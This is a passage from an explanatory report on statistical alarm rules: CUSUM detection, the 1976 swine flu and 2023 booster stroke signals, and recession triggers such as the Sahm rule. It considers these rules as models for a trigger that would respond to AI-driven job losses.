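The table gives average run lengths in months for k = 0.5, assuming independent readings that follow a bell curve. The standard published figures are for a two-sided rule, which detects both rises and falls. A rule that detects only falls roughly doubles the average time between false alarms and barely changes the detection delays.

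| Rule | Between false alarms, two-sided | Between false alarms, one-sided | To detect a shift of 0.5 SD | To detect a shift of 1 SD | To detect a shift of 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 336 | 27 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 930 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Single month beyond 3 SD | 370 | 740 | 155 | 44 | 2.0 |

With monthly data, a one-sided CUSUM with h = 4 gives a false alarm every 28 years on average and detects a one-standard-deviation shift in a little over eight months. Raising h to 5 extends the average time between false alarms to about 77 years and adds two months of delay. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, calculates that a two-sided CUSUM with h of about 4.77 has the same false alarm rate as the single-month rule, one every 370 months on average. At that setting, the CUSUM detects the shift in about 10 months, while the single-month rule takes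 44. The single-month rule is slightly faster only when the change is sudden and very large.

The intervals between false alarms vary widely, so the first can come well before the 28-year average. The chance of a false alarm in the first five years is about 16 percent with h = 4 and 6 percent with h = 5. Which of these is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954 and proposed judging it by its average run lengths. In 1971 Gary Lorden asked which rule has the shortest worst-case delay among those with at least a given average time between false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he proved that the CUSUM is nearly optimal when that time is very long. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for any such time. These proofs assume independent readings and known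 distributions before and after the change. If the real shift is twice as large as the designer expected, or builds up gradually, another rule may be faster.

The CUSUM's advantage also appears in less tidy data. Fricker and colleagues simulated daily illness counts with seasonal and weekday patterns, and adjusted every rule to give false alarms equally often. The CUSUM did significantly better than the EARS rules in all their scenarios. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tested the rules on real cases of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. With a false alarm about every 200 days, a CUSUM with a 28-day baseline detected every outbreak, while C1 detected 53 percent and C3 60 percent. Its average delay was 8.5 days, compared with 55 days for C1 and 18 for C3 in the outbreaks they detected.

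### What breaks the figures

In Bédubourg and Le Strat's comparison, the CUSUM flagged 44 percent of outbreak-free weeks at the software's default settings, k = 1.04 and h = 2.26. With independent, normally distributed data and a known baseline, those settings should give one false alarm in roughly 570 weeks, so anyone relying on the published run lengths would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds. A likely reason for the gap is that many of the simulated diseases varied more than the rule assumed. A CUSUM that isn't reset can also stay above its limit for many weeks, each of which counts as an error.

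Monthly employment data violate most of the same assumptions, and an unstable baseline may be the most serious problem. If a designer calculates "normal" from twelve independent months, chance alone typically puts the average off by 0.29 standard deviations. If it is off by 0.25 in the direction that makes later months look weak, the one-sided CUSUM with h = 4 gives a false alarm about every six years instead of every 28. If it is off by the same amount in the other direction, a real one-standard-deviation shift takes 13 months to detect instead of 8.4.

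A baseline that was accurate for its own period can also be wrong for the present. Van Deursen, Raven and colleagues (2025), in *A “Pandemic-Proof” Methodology for Outbreak Detection Adapted From COVID-19’s Impact on Notifications*, found that reports of 10 out of 25 infectious diseases in the Netherlands fell significantly during the pandemic. Whooping cough dropped to about 1 percent of its usual level in 2021. If such years stay in the baseline, an ordinary year afterwards can look like an outbreak. Correcting for them changed the alarm thresholds noticeably, but changed the number of alarms only for malaria and mumps. For hiring, the baseline may be too high rather than too low. Massenkoff and McCrory used 2022 as their baseline, when the US labor market was unusually strong, so a return to normal could look like a loss. If that baseline were too high by half a standard deviation, the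 CUSUM would fire after 27 months on average even if AI had no effect.

**Autocorrelation** means that each month's error resembles the previous month's. The CUSUM counts each low reading as new evidence, so it counts an error that persists for several months several times. If 30 percent of each month's error carries over to the next, the interval between false alarms falls from 28 years to about four or five, according to a standard approximation. The US household survey's errors carry over because its monthly samples overlap. Autocorrelation is much stronger in twelve-month averages, like those Atkinson and Yamco use. Two consecutive averages share eleven of their twelve months, so their correlation is about 0.92 even if the monthly errors are independent.

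The usual remedy is to forecast each reading from earlier ones and run the CUSUM on the forecast errors, as Fricker and colleagues did. But a forecast that adapts too quickly will adjust to a change before the CUSUM can detect it. If the forecast is simply last month's value, a permanent fall in hiring shows up in only one forecast error. Designers can instead keep the original baseline and raise h until simulations with realistic autocorrelation give the false-alarm rate they want, though detection then takes longer.

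Seasonality is easier to handle because it is predictable. Young people's job starts rise when they leave school or college, so a designer has to compare each month with the same month in other years or use seasonally adjusted figures. With only one baseline year, the designer has to compare one noisy June with another, and the difference has a standard deviation about 40 percent larger than if the comparison were with a well-measured June average.

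**Reporting lags** add to every delay given so far. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, found that the typical time from taking a specimen to reporting it was between 7 and 28 days, depending on the organism. Some laboratories also send results in batches, which creates peaks unrelated to disease. The main US employment figures arrive within weeks, which adds little to a delay of eight months. The American Community Survey is much slower, and a trigger based on it could fire more than a year late whatever its limit.

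**Revised data** cause more trouble for a CUSUM than for a single-month rule because old readings remain in the total. In the worked example, suppose the statistics agency later revises month 7 from 1.6 to 1.1. The total in month 10 falls from 4.2 to 3.7, and the alarm disappears after the government has already acted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises US payroll figures this way every month, but it revises the household survey's figures mainly when it updates its seasonal adjustment. A law has to specify whether the trigger uses the first published figures or waits for the revised ones.

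Changes in measurement can be harder to spot than revisions. During the pandemic, Simms and colleagues ran a daily version of the Farrington method that adjusted cases for the number of tests in 316 local areas in England. In March 2021, secondary schools began regular rapid testing. The number of tests rose sharply and then fell, and about a week later more areas received a red rating because positive results had risen as a share of tests. The team removed the adjustment and used case numbers alone. A trigger responds to a change in measurement as it would to a real change, and the revised ADP estimates raised the same problem.

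Watching many series at once multiplies false alarms. The English COVID system rated an area red if cases exceeded a 99 percent limit on at least two of the past 14 days, or exceeded the expected number on at least 12 of them. If the days were independent, chance alone would turn an area red about 1.5 percent of the time, or almost five of the 316 areas on a typical day.

For employment, suppose a government runs a one-sided CUSUM with h = 4 on each of 22 occupational groups. Each gives a false alarm every 28 years, but if they are independent, the set gives one about every 15 months. To reduce that to one every 28 years, the government would have to raise h to about 7, which would lengthen the average delay from 8.4 to 14 months. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* warns that such corrections can be extremely conservative. This one probably would be, because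 a recession hits many occupations together and their false alarms would tend to coincide. A government that chooses one series in advance avoids the extra delay, but it will miss losses in the occupations it left out.

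## Two health decisions made on weak alarms

After an alarm, officials have to decide how strongly to respond. In 1976, American health officials responded to a handful of swine flu cases by trying to vaccinate the whole country, but the pandemic they feared never came. In January 2023, they responded to a possible link between a COVID-19 vaccine and strokes by investigating it and telling the public, without changing their vaccination advice. The link was probably not real.

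### The 1976 swine flu program

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill, and one died after an overnight hike. On February 12 the CDC's laboratory reported swine flu in four of them, including the man who died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary, reconstructs what followed. By March doctors had confirmed 13 cases, and antibody tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators looked elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other person-to-person spread.

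The cases worried experts because almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and because they believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic follows whenever the virus's surface proteins change this much. They had little evidence for this, since reliable knowledge of how pandemics spread came only from 1918, 1957 and 1968.

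The CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on March 10. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they revealed these numbers only in later interviews. Few expected anything as severe as 1918. A 2 percent chance of a pandemic, combined with a 2 percent chance that it would be that severe, is 1 in 2,500. On March 13 the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and the only estimates were the ones the advisers had not shared.

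Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks to have it ready for the next flu season. Sencer used this deadline to ask for a single decision on both making the vaccine and giving it to everyone. He estimated the cost at $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. President Gerald Ford announced the program on March 24.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, had wanted to separate making the vaccine from using it. According to a reporter who was there, he asked at the March 10 meeting at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered. In April he wrote to Sencer that the country should make the vaccine but need not use it unless swine flu broke out again, and that there was time to wait until September.

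CDC staff had already rejected stockpiling. An injection takes two weeks to produce immunity, but an infected person falls ill within days, and the staff feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Officials also feared being blamed if people died after the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator", as one of Sencer's colleagues warned him. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later recalled the reasoning at the White House as "So why decide twice?"

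Vaccinations began on October 1, about three months late, mainly because of a dispute over legal liability. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The CDC's new surveillance system then detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the program on December 16, and mass vaccination never resumed. Epidemiologists later estimated that there was about one excess case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in total.

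Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". Because of the egg supply, officials had to decide in March whether to make the vaccine, but they could have waited months to decide whether to give it to people. Ford's announcement committed the government to both, and nobody had set a date or criteria for reconsidering the decision to vaccinate.

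The manufacturers had also combined all the available vaccine against another flu strain, A/Victoria, with the swine flu vaccine. When A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, officials had already stopped using the swine flu vaccine. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to release both vaccines or neither, and he released the combined vaccine for people at high risk.

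### What a second decision would have been worth

Stockpiling the vaccine would have saved at most a quarter of the budget, because the other three quarters paid for the vaccine itself. The larger benefit would have been fewer side effects.

Suppose vaccinating 200 million people causes 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and one in twenty patients dies. Vaccinating everyone beforehand would then cause 100 deaths whether or not a pandemic comes. Suppose also that it would save 25,000 lives in a pandemic, and that waiting for an outbreak would lose 30 percent of that benefit, or 7,500 lives. The pandemic figures are invented. Waiting then leads to 7,600 deaths if the pandemic comes, including 100 from the side effects of the later vaccinations, and none if it doesn't.

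| Chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths from vaccinating first | Expected deaths from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 1,520 |
| 2% | 100 | 152 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 15 |

The two choices are equally good at a probability of 100 ÷ 7,600, or 1.3 percent. If waiting lost only a tenth of the benefit, that probability would be 3.8 percent. On these assumptions, vaccinating first was the better choice across most of the advisers' range in March, and the staff's worry about air travel was a serious argument.

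But officials didn't have to rely on the March probabilities, because they had no vaccine to give until autumn. By then, winter in the Southern Hemisphere had passed without a swine flu epidemic. If that reduced the chance of a pandemic from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, waiting had become the better choice. A review in September would have caused almost no further delay, since the program was already running late.

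### The 2023 stroke signal

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the CDC and nine American healthcare organisations, with records on about 12.5 million people. From autumn 2022 it monitored the bivalent COVID-19 boosters, which target two strains of the virus. Each week its analysts compared people who had received the booster in the past 21 days with people who had received it 22 to 42 days earlier. They matched the groups by calendar date, age, sex, race or ethnicity, and healthcare organisation. If the booster caused strokes soon after vaccination, the more recently vaccinated group should have had more of them.

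The Pfizer-BioNTech booster met the criterion for a signal for ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel, in people aged 65 and over. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) reported 130 strokes in the first three weeks after vaccination and 92 in the next three, an adjusted rate ratio of 1.47. By then the signal had lasted seven weeks, and the ratio had fallen from an initial 1.92.

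If the 1.47 had reflected a real effect, the vaccine would have caused about 42 of the 130 strokes. The agencies told the Pink Sheet that those strokes occurred among about 550,000 vaccinated people (*Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines*), so the risk would have been about 1 in 13,000. At that rate, the 13.7 million doses of this booster that older Americans had received by early April would have caused about 1,000 extra strokes, too many for officials to ignore.

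On January 13 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration announced that the signal was "very unlikely" to represent a true risk (FDA, 2023). They pointed out that Medicare data, veterans' records and other countries' monitoring had shown nothing similar, and they kept recommending the booster.

### Testing every week

As the previous section showed, repeated tests at the 5 percent level eventually produce a false alarm. The Datalink reduces this risk by requiring a one-sided p-value below 0.01. If each week adds the same amount of data, that threshold keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent for about 13 tests. The analysts had run 13 tests by January 8, the last day of data before the notice.

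Vaccine monitoring programs also use the maximized sequential probability ratio test. Each week it compares how likely the counts are under the best-fitting increase in risk and under no increase, and signals when the ratio passes a limit. Statisticians set that limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole planned period stays at a chosen level, such as 5 percent. They don't have to keep making the test stricter, because the monitoring has a planned end. *Rapid Cycle Analysis (RCA) to monitor the safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (Klein, Donahue and Weintraub, 2022) describes the Datalink's plan to monitor for about two years.

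Neither method adjusts for the number of outcomes monitored. Klein and colleagues' protocol compares rates for 19 conditions, from appendicitis to stroke, across two vaccines and two adult age groups, for a total of 76 comparisons. If each comparison had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 53 percent, even if each comparison were run once instead of weekly. The real figure is probably lower because some of these conditions are too rare in adults to produce many alarms, but one false alarm in a season would not be surprising.

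A one-sided p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a two-sided one of 0.01, which, by the formula of Sellke and colleagues, can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most about 8. If an official had given any one of these conditions a 2 percent chance of being a real side effect, the signal would have raised that to 14 percent at most. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss all such signals. CDC and FDA's *CDC & FDA Identify Preliminary COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Signal* (2023) reports that the Datalink had already found one real risk from COVID-19 vaccines, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle).

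### Why the signal faded

The ratio kept falling as data accumulated. The February figures come from Shimabukuro's *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (2023), and the April figures from Shimabukuro's *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (2023).

| Data through | Strokes, days 1–21 | Strokes, days 22–42 | Rate ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
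| January 8 | 130 | 92 | 1.47 (1.11–1.95) | 0.005 | Yes |
| February 4 | 143 | 117 | 1.36 (1.05–1.76) | 0.011 | No |
| April 8 | 158 | 145 | 1.26 (0.99–1.60) | 0.032 | No |

The early ratio of 1.92 was probably inflated in the way Gelman and Carlin describe.

The comparison group caused much of the remaining gap. When the analysts compared newly boosted people with eligible people who had not had the booster, the ratio for the first three weeks was 1.07, which is compatible with no effect. For days 22 to 42 it was 0.76, so strokes were unusually rare in the baseline weeks. Dividing 1.07 by 0.76 gives 1.41, close to the original signal. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of that increase comes from the low baseline. By September 2025, a CDC presentation gave days 43 to 63 as the comparison period, which avoids those weeks.

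The analysts also split people by whether they had received a flu vaccine on the same day. In January the ratio was 2.00 for people given a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine, the types meant for older people, and 1.03 for those given no flu vaccine. The ratio of 2.00, which seemed to explain the alarm, came from 40 strokes in the first period and 20 in the second, when the rate among unboosted people predicted about 35 in each. Again, the shortage in the second period was larger than the excess in the first.

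Most later studies found no increase in stroke risk. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) compared each patient's risk soon after vaccination with the same patient's risk at other times. Based on 4,933 strokes in southern California, it estimated a risk ratio of 0.90 for the first 21 days after the Pfizer-BioNTech booster (95 percent interval 0.73 to 1.12). MDedge reports that a study of 11,001 strokes among Medicare patients found ratios between 0.72 and 1.12, none of them significant. Shimabukuro's *Update on COVID-19 and influenza vaccine safety* (October 2023) reviewed seven analyses, including ones from England, France and Israel, and found no clear pattern of increased risk.

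A few results remain unexplained. In the Medicare study, strokes were more common in some periods after people had both vaccines on the same day. Xu and colleagues found a ratio of 2.13 over 42 days among people under 65 who had both. After they checked the medical records, the ratio rose to 2.34 but was no longer significant, because only 24 of the 37 strokes were confirmed, so the result is weak evidence either way. A study at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, *Incidence of ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination*, also reported a signal, but it provides little independent confirmation because Kaiser Northwest belongs to the Datalink and the study copied the Datalink's method.

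### What each response cost

In 1976, officials feared that if they waited, a pandemic would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Waiting in 2023 instead meant continuing to vaccinate, which might have led to more strokes. But suspending the booster would have left older people less protected in the middle of winter. The agencies cited data showing that the booster cut hospitalisations almost threefold compared with earlier vaccination alone. They also cited a nearly 19-fold reduction in deaths, but that was relative to unvaccinated people, so it overstates what the booster added.

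The 1976 response cost $135 million and took health workers away from other programs. Officials stopped vaccinating after eleven weeks, but they could not undo the 40 million injections already given. The 2023 response mainly took analysts' time, and the agencies could still have restricted the booster if the evidence had grown stronger.

The 2023 investigators also checked the data for errors between steps, tried other comparison groups, read patients' records and consulted other monitoring systems. Any of these checks could have changed the advice. In 1976 the CDC built an excellent surveillance system, but no one had decided how little flu would justify calling off the vaccinations. Officials eventually stopped the program because the system detected side effects.

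The effect on public trust is hard to establish in either case. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the swine flu program had little effect on the general public, though they admitted nobody had good information. Doctors, journalists and politicians remembered it as a "fiasco". In 2023 the notice led to mixed headlines, and within days PolitiFact was checking claims about strokes on social media. Americans received about 3 million more bivalent boosters in the four weeks after January 11, but demand usually falls late in the season, so we can't tell from this figure whether the notice put people off.

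### Preparing on weaker evidence than acting

Both cases suggest that governments should require less evidence to prepare than to act. The cost-loss rule supports this when preparation costs little compared with the loss it could help avert. With the invented figures above, a stockpile would have saved 17,500 lives in a pandemic even after the delay. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent, $100 million of vaccine would cost about $290,000 per life saved, in 1976 dollars and before the cost of giving it. At 20 percent, it would cost about $29,000. Buying the vaccine in March therefore looks defensible, even though it accounted for most of the spending.

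Preparing first is useful only if officials can learn something before they act, and if acting later still works. If the vaccine had been ready in March and the virus had already been spreading, pausing for review might have led to more deaths than the side effects did.

A more serious objection is that preparation creates pressure to proceed. As the remark about the refrigerator shows, once a vaccine exists, officials who hold it back can be blamed for every death. In 1976, Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant health secretary, also saw the program as a chance to promote preventive medicine. People with that hope are unlikely to want the vaccine left in storage.

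Alexander's proposal would have reduced this pressure. Officials who held the vaccine back could have pointed to a condition for its use that they had announced in March, before the vaccine existed. But Ford had promised vaccine to every American in an election year, and he could still have overruled a technical condition if he feared the headlines. He would have been less likely to overrule it if he had announced it along with the order for vaccine.

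Announcing a weak signal can also do harm. In February 1976, the officials investigating the Fort Dix outbreak agreed to avoid publicity until they knew more. Within days the CDC dropped that agreement, saying leaks were imminent, and mentioned the 1918 pandemic at its press briefing. The comparison reached the front page of the *New York Times* and stayed in the minds of officials and reporters.

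Staying silent is also risky, because if the signal leaks, the silence can look like a cover-up. The agencies were probably right to publish in 2023, but they did it badly. The Datalink had detected the signal in late November, and the mid-January notice left out that date, the number of strokes and the rate ratio. Readers learned that there might be a problem but couldn't judge its size. Shimabukuro and Klein presented the figures publicly thirteen days later, after the headlines had appeared.

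## Recession rules and automatic unemployment benefits

After both health alarms, officials still had to decide what to do. Claudia Sahm, then a Federal Reserve economist, wanted to remove that step for recessions. Her chapter *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (Brookings, 2019) proposed that the government automatically pay everyone a lump sum when the national unemployment rate rises by at least 0.50 percentage points. The payments would total 0.7 percent of GDP, or about $200 billion at 2024 GDP. They would continue in later years only if the cumulative rise reached 2.0 points, so the larger commitment requires stronger evidence.

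### How the Sahm rule works

The rule takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average from the previous twelve months. It fires if the difference is at least 0.5 points. In May, June and July 2024 the rate was 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, and the lowest average in the preceding year was 3.6 percent:

(4.0 + 4.1 + 4.3) ÷ 3 = 4.13

4.13 − 3.60 = 0.53

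The indicator had been 0.43 in June, according to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, so the July figure set it off.

Averaging over three months reduces the noise, and subtracting a recent low lets the rule respond to a rise from any starting level. But the lowest of twelve noisy averages is usually a little too low by chance, so the indicator would average around 0.05 points even if the true rate never moved. This matters little for a national threshold of 0.5 points.

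*Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) reports that the Sahm rule detected all nine US recessions between 1960 and 2022 without a false alarm, on average 2.1 months after they began. The committee of economists that officially dates recessions has taken 6.3 months on average to announce that one has begun, and took 11 months in 2008. Sixty-two years without a false alarm suggests a very long average time between false alarms, but Sahm chose the threshold after seeing most of that history. In June 2003 the indicator came right up to the 0.5-point threshold with no recession, so a lower threshold would have given a false alarm. Econbrowser found three false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 points, using the data as first published.

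### The 2024 false alarm

No recession followed after the Sahm rule was triggered in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* noted at the time that the economy had grown at annual rates of 1.4 and 2.8 percent in the first two quarters of that year. If Congress had adopted Sahm's proposal, the government would have sent out about $200 billion.

Sahm herself had warned against trusting the rule's signal. A week before the rule fired, she wrote that "a recession is not imminent", citing consumer spending and payrolls, according to Fortune (2024). On the day it fired, she said "this time really could be different", though she thought the risk of recession had risen (Daniel 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*).

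In a column excerpted in Metals Mine's *Why might this time be different?*, she argued that the main reason was people returning to the labor force after the pandemic somewhat faster than employers were creating jobs. Others, including New Deal democrat (2024) in *Further on why the big increase in immigration has been distorting*, emphasised that immigration was distorting the signal. New arrivals count as unemployed while they look for work, so they can raise the unemployment rate without anyone losing a job.

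Suppose 1,000 people are in the labor force and 36 of them are unemployed, a rate of 3.6 percent. Another 15 people start looking for work, and 9 of them find it. Now 42 of 1,015 people are unemployed, a rate of 4.14 percent. The rate has risen by more than half a point, enough to trigger the rule if it lasts, even though 9 more people have jobs.

Demand for workers was also falling, so labor supply probably wasn't the whole explanation. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat 2025, since updated with data to August 2026) reports that job vacancies dropped from about two per unemployed person in 2022 to one in 2024, and that industrial production shrank for parts of 2023 and 2024. But two vacancies per unemployed person was extraordinarily high, and employers could withdraw many of those vacancies without cutting jobs.

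In the past, a half-point rise in unemployment signalled a recession because it usually meant employers were cutting jobs. The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory links the rule's criteria to recessions. Sahm likewise calls such indicators "empirical regularities from the past, not laws of nature". The threshold depends on the labor force growing at roughly its past rate, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

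By late 2026 the distortion had reversed. The labor force shrank by a million in a year, and unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 partly because people had left it (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Suppose 42 of 1,000 people are unemployed, then employers cut 10 jobs and 15 people stop working or looking for work. Now 37 of 985 people are unemployed, so the rate has fallen from 4.2 to 3.8 percent even though fewer people have jobs. The Sahm indicator stood at 0.00 on December 3, the day before the November figures, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026). That is reassuring about layoffs, but less so about people who have left the labor force. A trigger for AI job losses would face the same problem if young people who can't find a first job give up looking.

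A false alarm can also be hard to tell from a successful warning. The economics blog The Money Illusion (2024) pointed out that preventing a recession would be a greater achievement for the rule than predicting one. The Federal Reserve did cut interest rates in September 2024, but the economy was growing before the cut. Since the rule is supposed to detect recessions that have already begun, the cut doesn't make the 2024 alarm a successful warning.

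### Adding job vacancies

Vacancies usually fall as unemployment rises at the start of a recession. Michaillat and Saez therefore calculate a second indicator, which measures how far the three-month average vacancy rate has fallen from its highest level in the past year, and use whichever of the two indicators is smaller. The smaller number is less noisy because random blips in unemployment and vacancies rarely coincide. This allowed Michaillat and Saez to lower the threshold to 0.3 points without adding false alarms before 2023. The lower threshold more than made up for the delay from waiting for both series to move.

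| Recession began | Months until the Sahm rule fired | Months until the combined rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | 4 | 2 |
| January 1970 | 1 | 0 |
| December 1973 | 6 | 2 |
| February 1980 | 0 | −1 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 2 |
| August 1990 | 2 | 0 |
| April 2001 | 2 | −1 |
| January 2008 | 1 | 3 |
| March 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Officials might have had to wait almost two months longer than the table shows, because each month's data come out early in the next month and Michaillat and Saez sometimes date a signal to the month before the indicator crossed its threshold. They do this when the earlier month's value was closer to the threshold.

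Michaillat and Saez also added an upper threshold of 0.8 points, the highest that would have detected every recession since 1960. Between the two thresholds, the probability of a recession rises in a straight line. In August 2024 the indicator was 0.54, which gives (0.54 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3), or 48 percent. This calculation treats the true dividing line as equally likely to be anywhere between the two thresholds, since there have been too few recessions to narrow it down further. A probability could be more useful to a government than a yes-or-no signal, because it can be compared with the cost-loss ratio of each measure.

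The combined rule also gave a false alarm in 2024, and it did so before the Sahm rule, crossing 0.3 points that spring. Adding a second series protects against errors that affect only one of them, but in this case both were affected, because unemployment was rising and vacancies were falling as the labor market returned to normal.

Employ America compared unemployment, job openings and employment among people of prime working age across recessions, and found that the measure that gave the earliest warning varied from one downturn to the next.

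### Early warnings and precise ones

Michaillat's later study tests how well such rules work on recessions they were not fitted to. He built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies by varying the smoothing, the comparison period and the way he combined the two series. Only 1,028 could identify all 15 recessions since 1929 with no false alarms. None of the 4,356 indicators that used unemployment alone could do so at any threshold, so the Sahm rule cannot identify every recession over that longer period without false alarms.

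To choose among the perfect rules, he repeatedly cut off the data at an earlier date, picked a rule using only the data before that date, and scored it on the next episode. In a recession, a rule loses one point for each month in which it puts the probability of recession at zero, and 0.6 points for each month in which it puts the probability at 40 percent. In the 2023–2024 slowdown, which was not a recession, a rule loses one point for each month in which it puts the probability at 100 percent.

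| Rule chosen for | 1990 recession | 2008 recession | 2023–2024 slowdown | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest first warning | 3.9 | 7.0 | 23.0 | 7.9 |
| Earliest certainty | 0.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Most consistent timing | 5.6 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Widest gap between thresholds | 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The rule with the earliest warnings in past data indicated a recession with near certainty for all 24 months of the slowdown, which was a false alarm. It also did worse than the rule chosen for early certainty in both recessions shown here. The most consistently timed rule nearly avoided the false alarm but was slow to signal real recessions. A designer who picks the trigger that would have fired soonest in the past may therefore get one that is neither early nor reliable.

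*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) gives an extreme example, using an earlier version of Michaillat's method. The earliest rule among those with the best tradeoffs signaled recessions an average of 208.5 months ahead, or more than 17 years, with a standard deviation of 158 months. No government could have used this rule, even though it counted as perfect because it gave the right number of signals.

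In a simulation starting in 1978, Michaillat's procedure on average gave its first warning 1.2 months after a recession began and indicated a recession with certainty after 4.8 months, only a month and a half before the official announcement. It also signaled a recession in July 2024, the same month the Sahm rule did.

### A dozen recessions are not many

The United States has had only 12 recessions since 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Recession* (2024). A perfect record over so few events is weak evidence that a rule is reliable, because a rule that misses 28 percent of recessions would still catch nine in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the rule was chosen before the recessions happened, but Sahm had already seen eight of the nine when she published hers in 2019. Since then, the rule has fired correctly in 2020, when the recession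 was obvious without it, and wrongly in 2024.

Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose a worthless rule has an even chance of classifying each of 15 recessions correctly. It would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 tries. If the rules were independent, a search of 95,832 of them would find about three with perfect records.

Michaillat's rules are clearly better than that. Of the 1,974 that were perfect through 1984, 1,917 were still perfect through 2014, after three more recessions. But the 2023–2024 slowdown eliminated about a third of the survivors, including the one his procedure had relied on since 1995. Thirty years of stability had shown that the rules worked on recessions like the earlier ones, but gave little evidence of how they would perform in a labor market recovering from a pandemic.

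The procedure's replacement rule gives a first warning at 0.47 points and a recession probability of 100% at 0.53. Its record was already perfect before the slowdown, when its lower threshold was 0.35. Its indicator peaked at 0.47 during the slowdown, so Michaillat's method raised the lower threshold to that value. The rule now separates the slowdown from the mildest recession by only 0.06 points, about half the standard error of a monthly change in the unemployment rate. It gave a recession probability of zero in August 2026, but it could easily misclassify the next unusual episode.

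Thresholds may not transfer between countries either. Australia's central bank prefers a threshold of 0.75 points, and a surprise jump in unemployment in November 2026 did not reach it, according to Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026). Sahm told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the country could cross her threshold within six to twelve months. Designing a trigger for AI job losses is harder than what these economists are doing, because there is no agreed past episode to fit it to.

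### Benefits that switch on by state

Congress created an automatic trigger for extra unemployment benefits in 1970. Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits program adds up to 20 more when a state's unemployment is high enough. Its triggers use two measures. The total unemployment rate comes from the household survey, and the insured rate is the number of people receiving regular benefits as a share of jobs the insurance covers. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese set out the conditions in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, another chapter of the 2019 book.

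| Extra weeks | Rate required | Look-back condition | Required of every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of its average in the same period of the past two years | Yes |
| 13 | Insured rate of 6% | None | No |
| 13 | Total rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the lower rate in the same period of the past two years | No |
| 7 more | Total rate of 8% | At least 110% of the lower rate in the same period of the past two years | No |

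Once benefits switch on or off, they stay that way for at least 13 weeks, so small movements around the threshold don't start and stop payments every month.

The look-back condition is meant to limit extra benefits to times when unemployment has risen. It works poorly when unemployment rises and stays high, such as when a state's total rate goes from 5 to 9 percent and remains there.

| Year at 9 percent | Lower rate in the previous two years | Rate needed for 13 weeks | Benefits |
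|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 6.5% | On |
| Second | 5% | 6.5% | On |
| Third | 9% | 9.9% | Off |

By the third year, the state has more long-term unemployed people than before, but the program stops paying them. During the Great Recession, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese would remove the look-back condition. In a simulated recession as severe as that one, removing it adds $7.7 billion a year to a program costing $15.7 billion. In a mild recession, it adds nothing.

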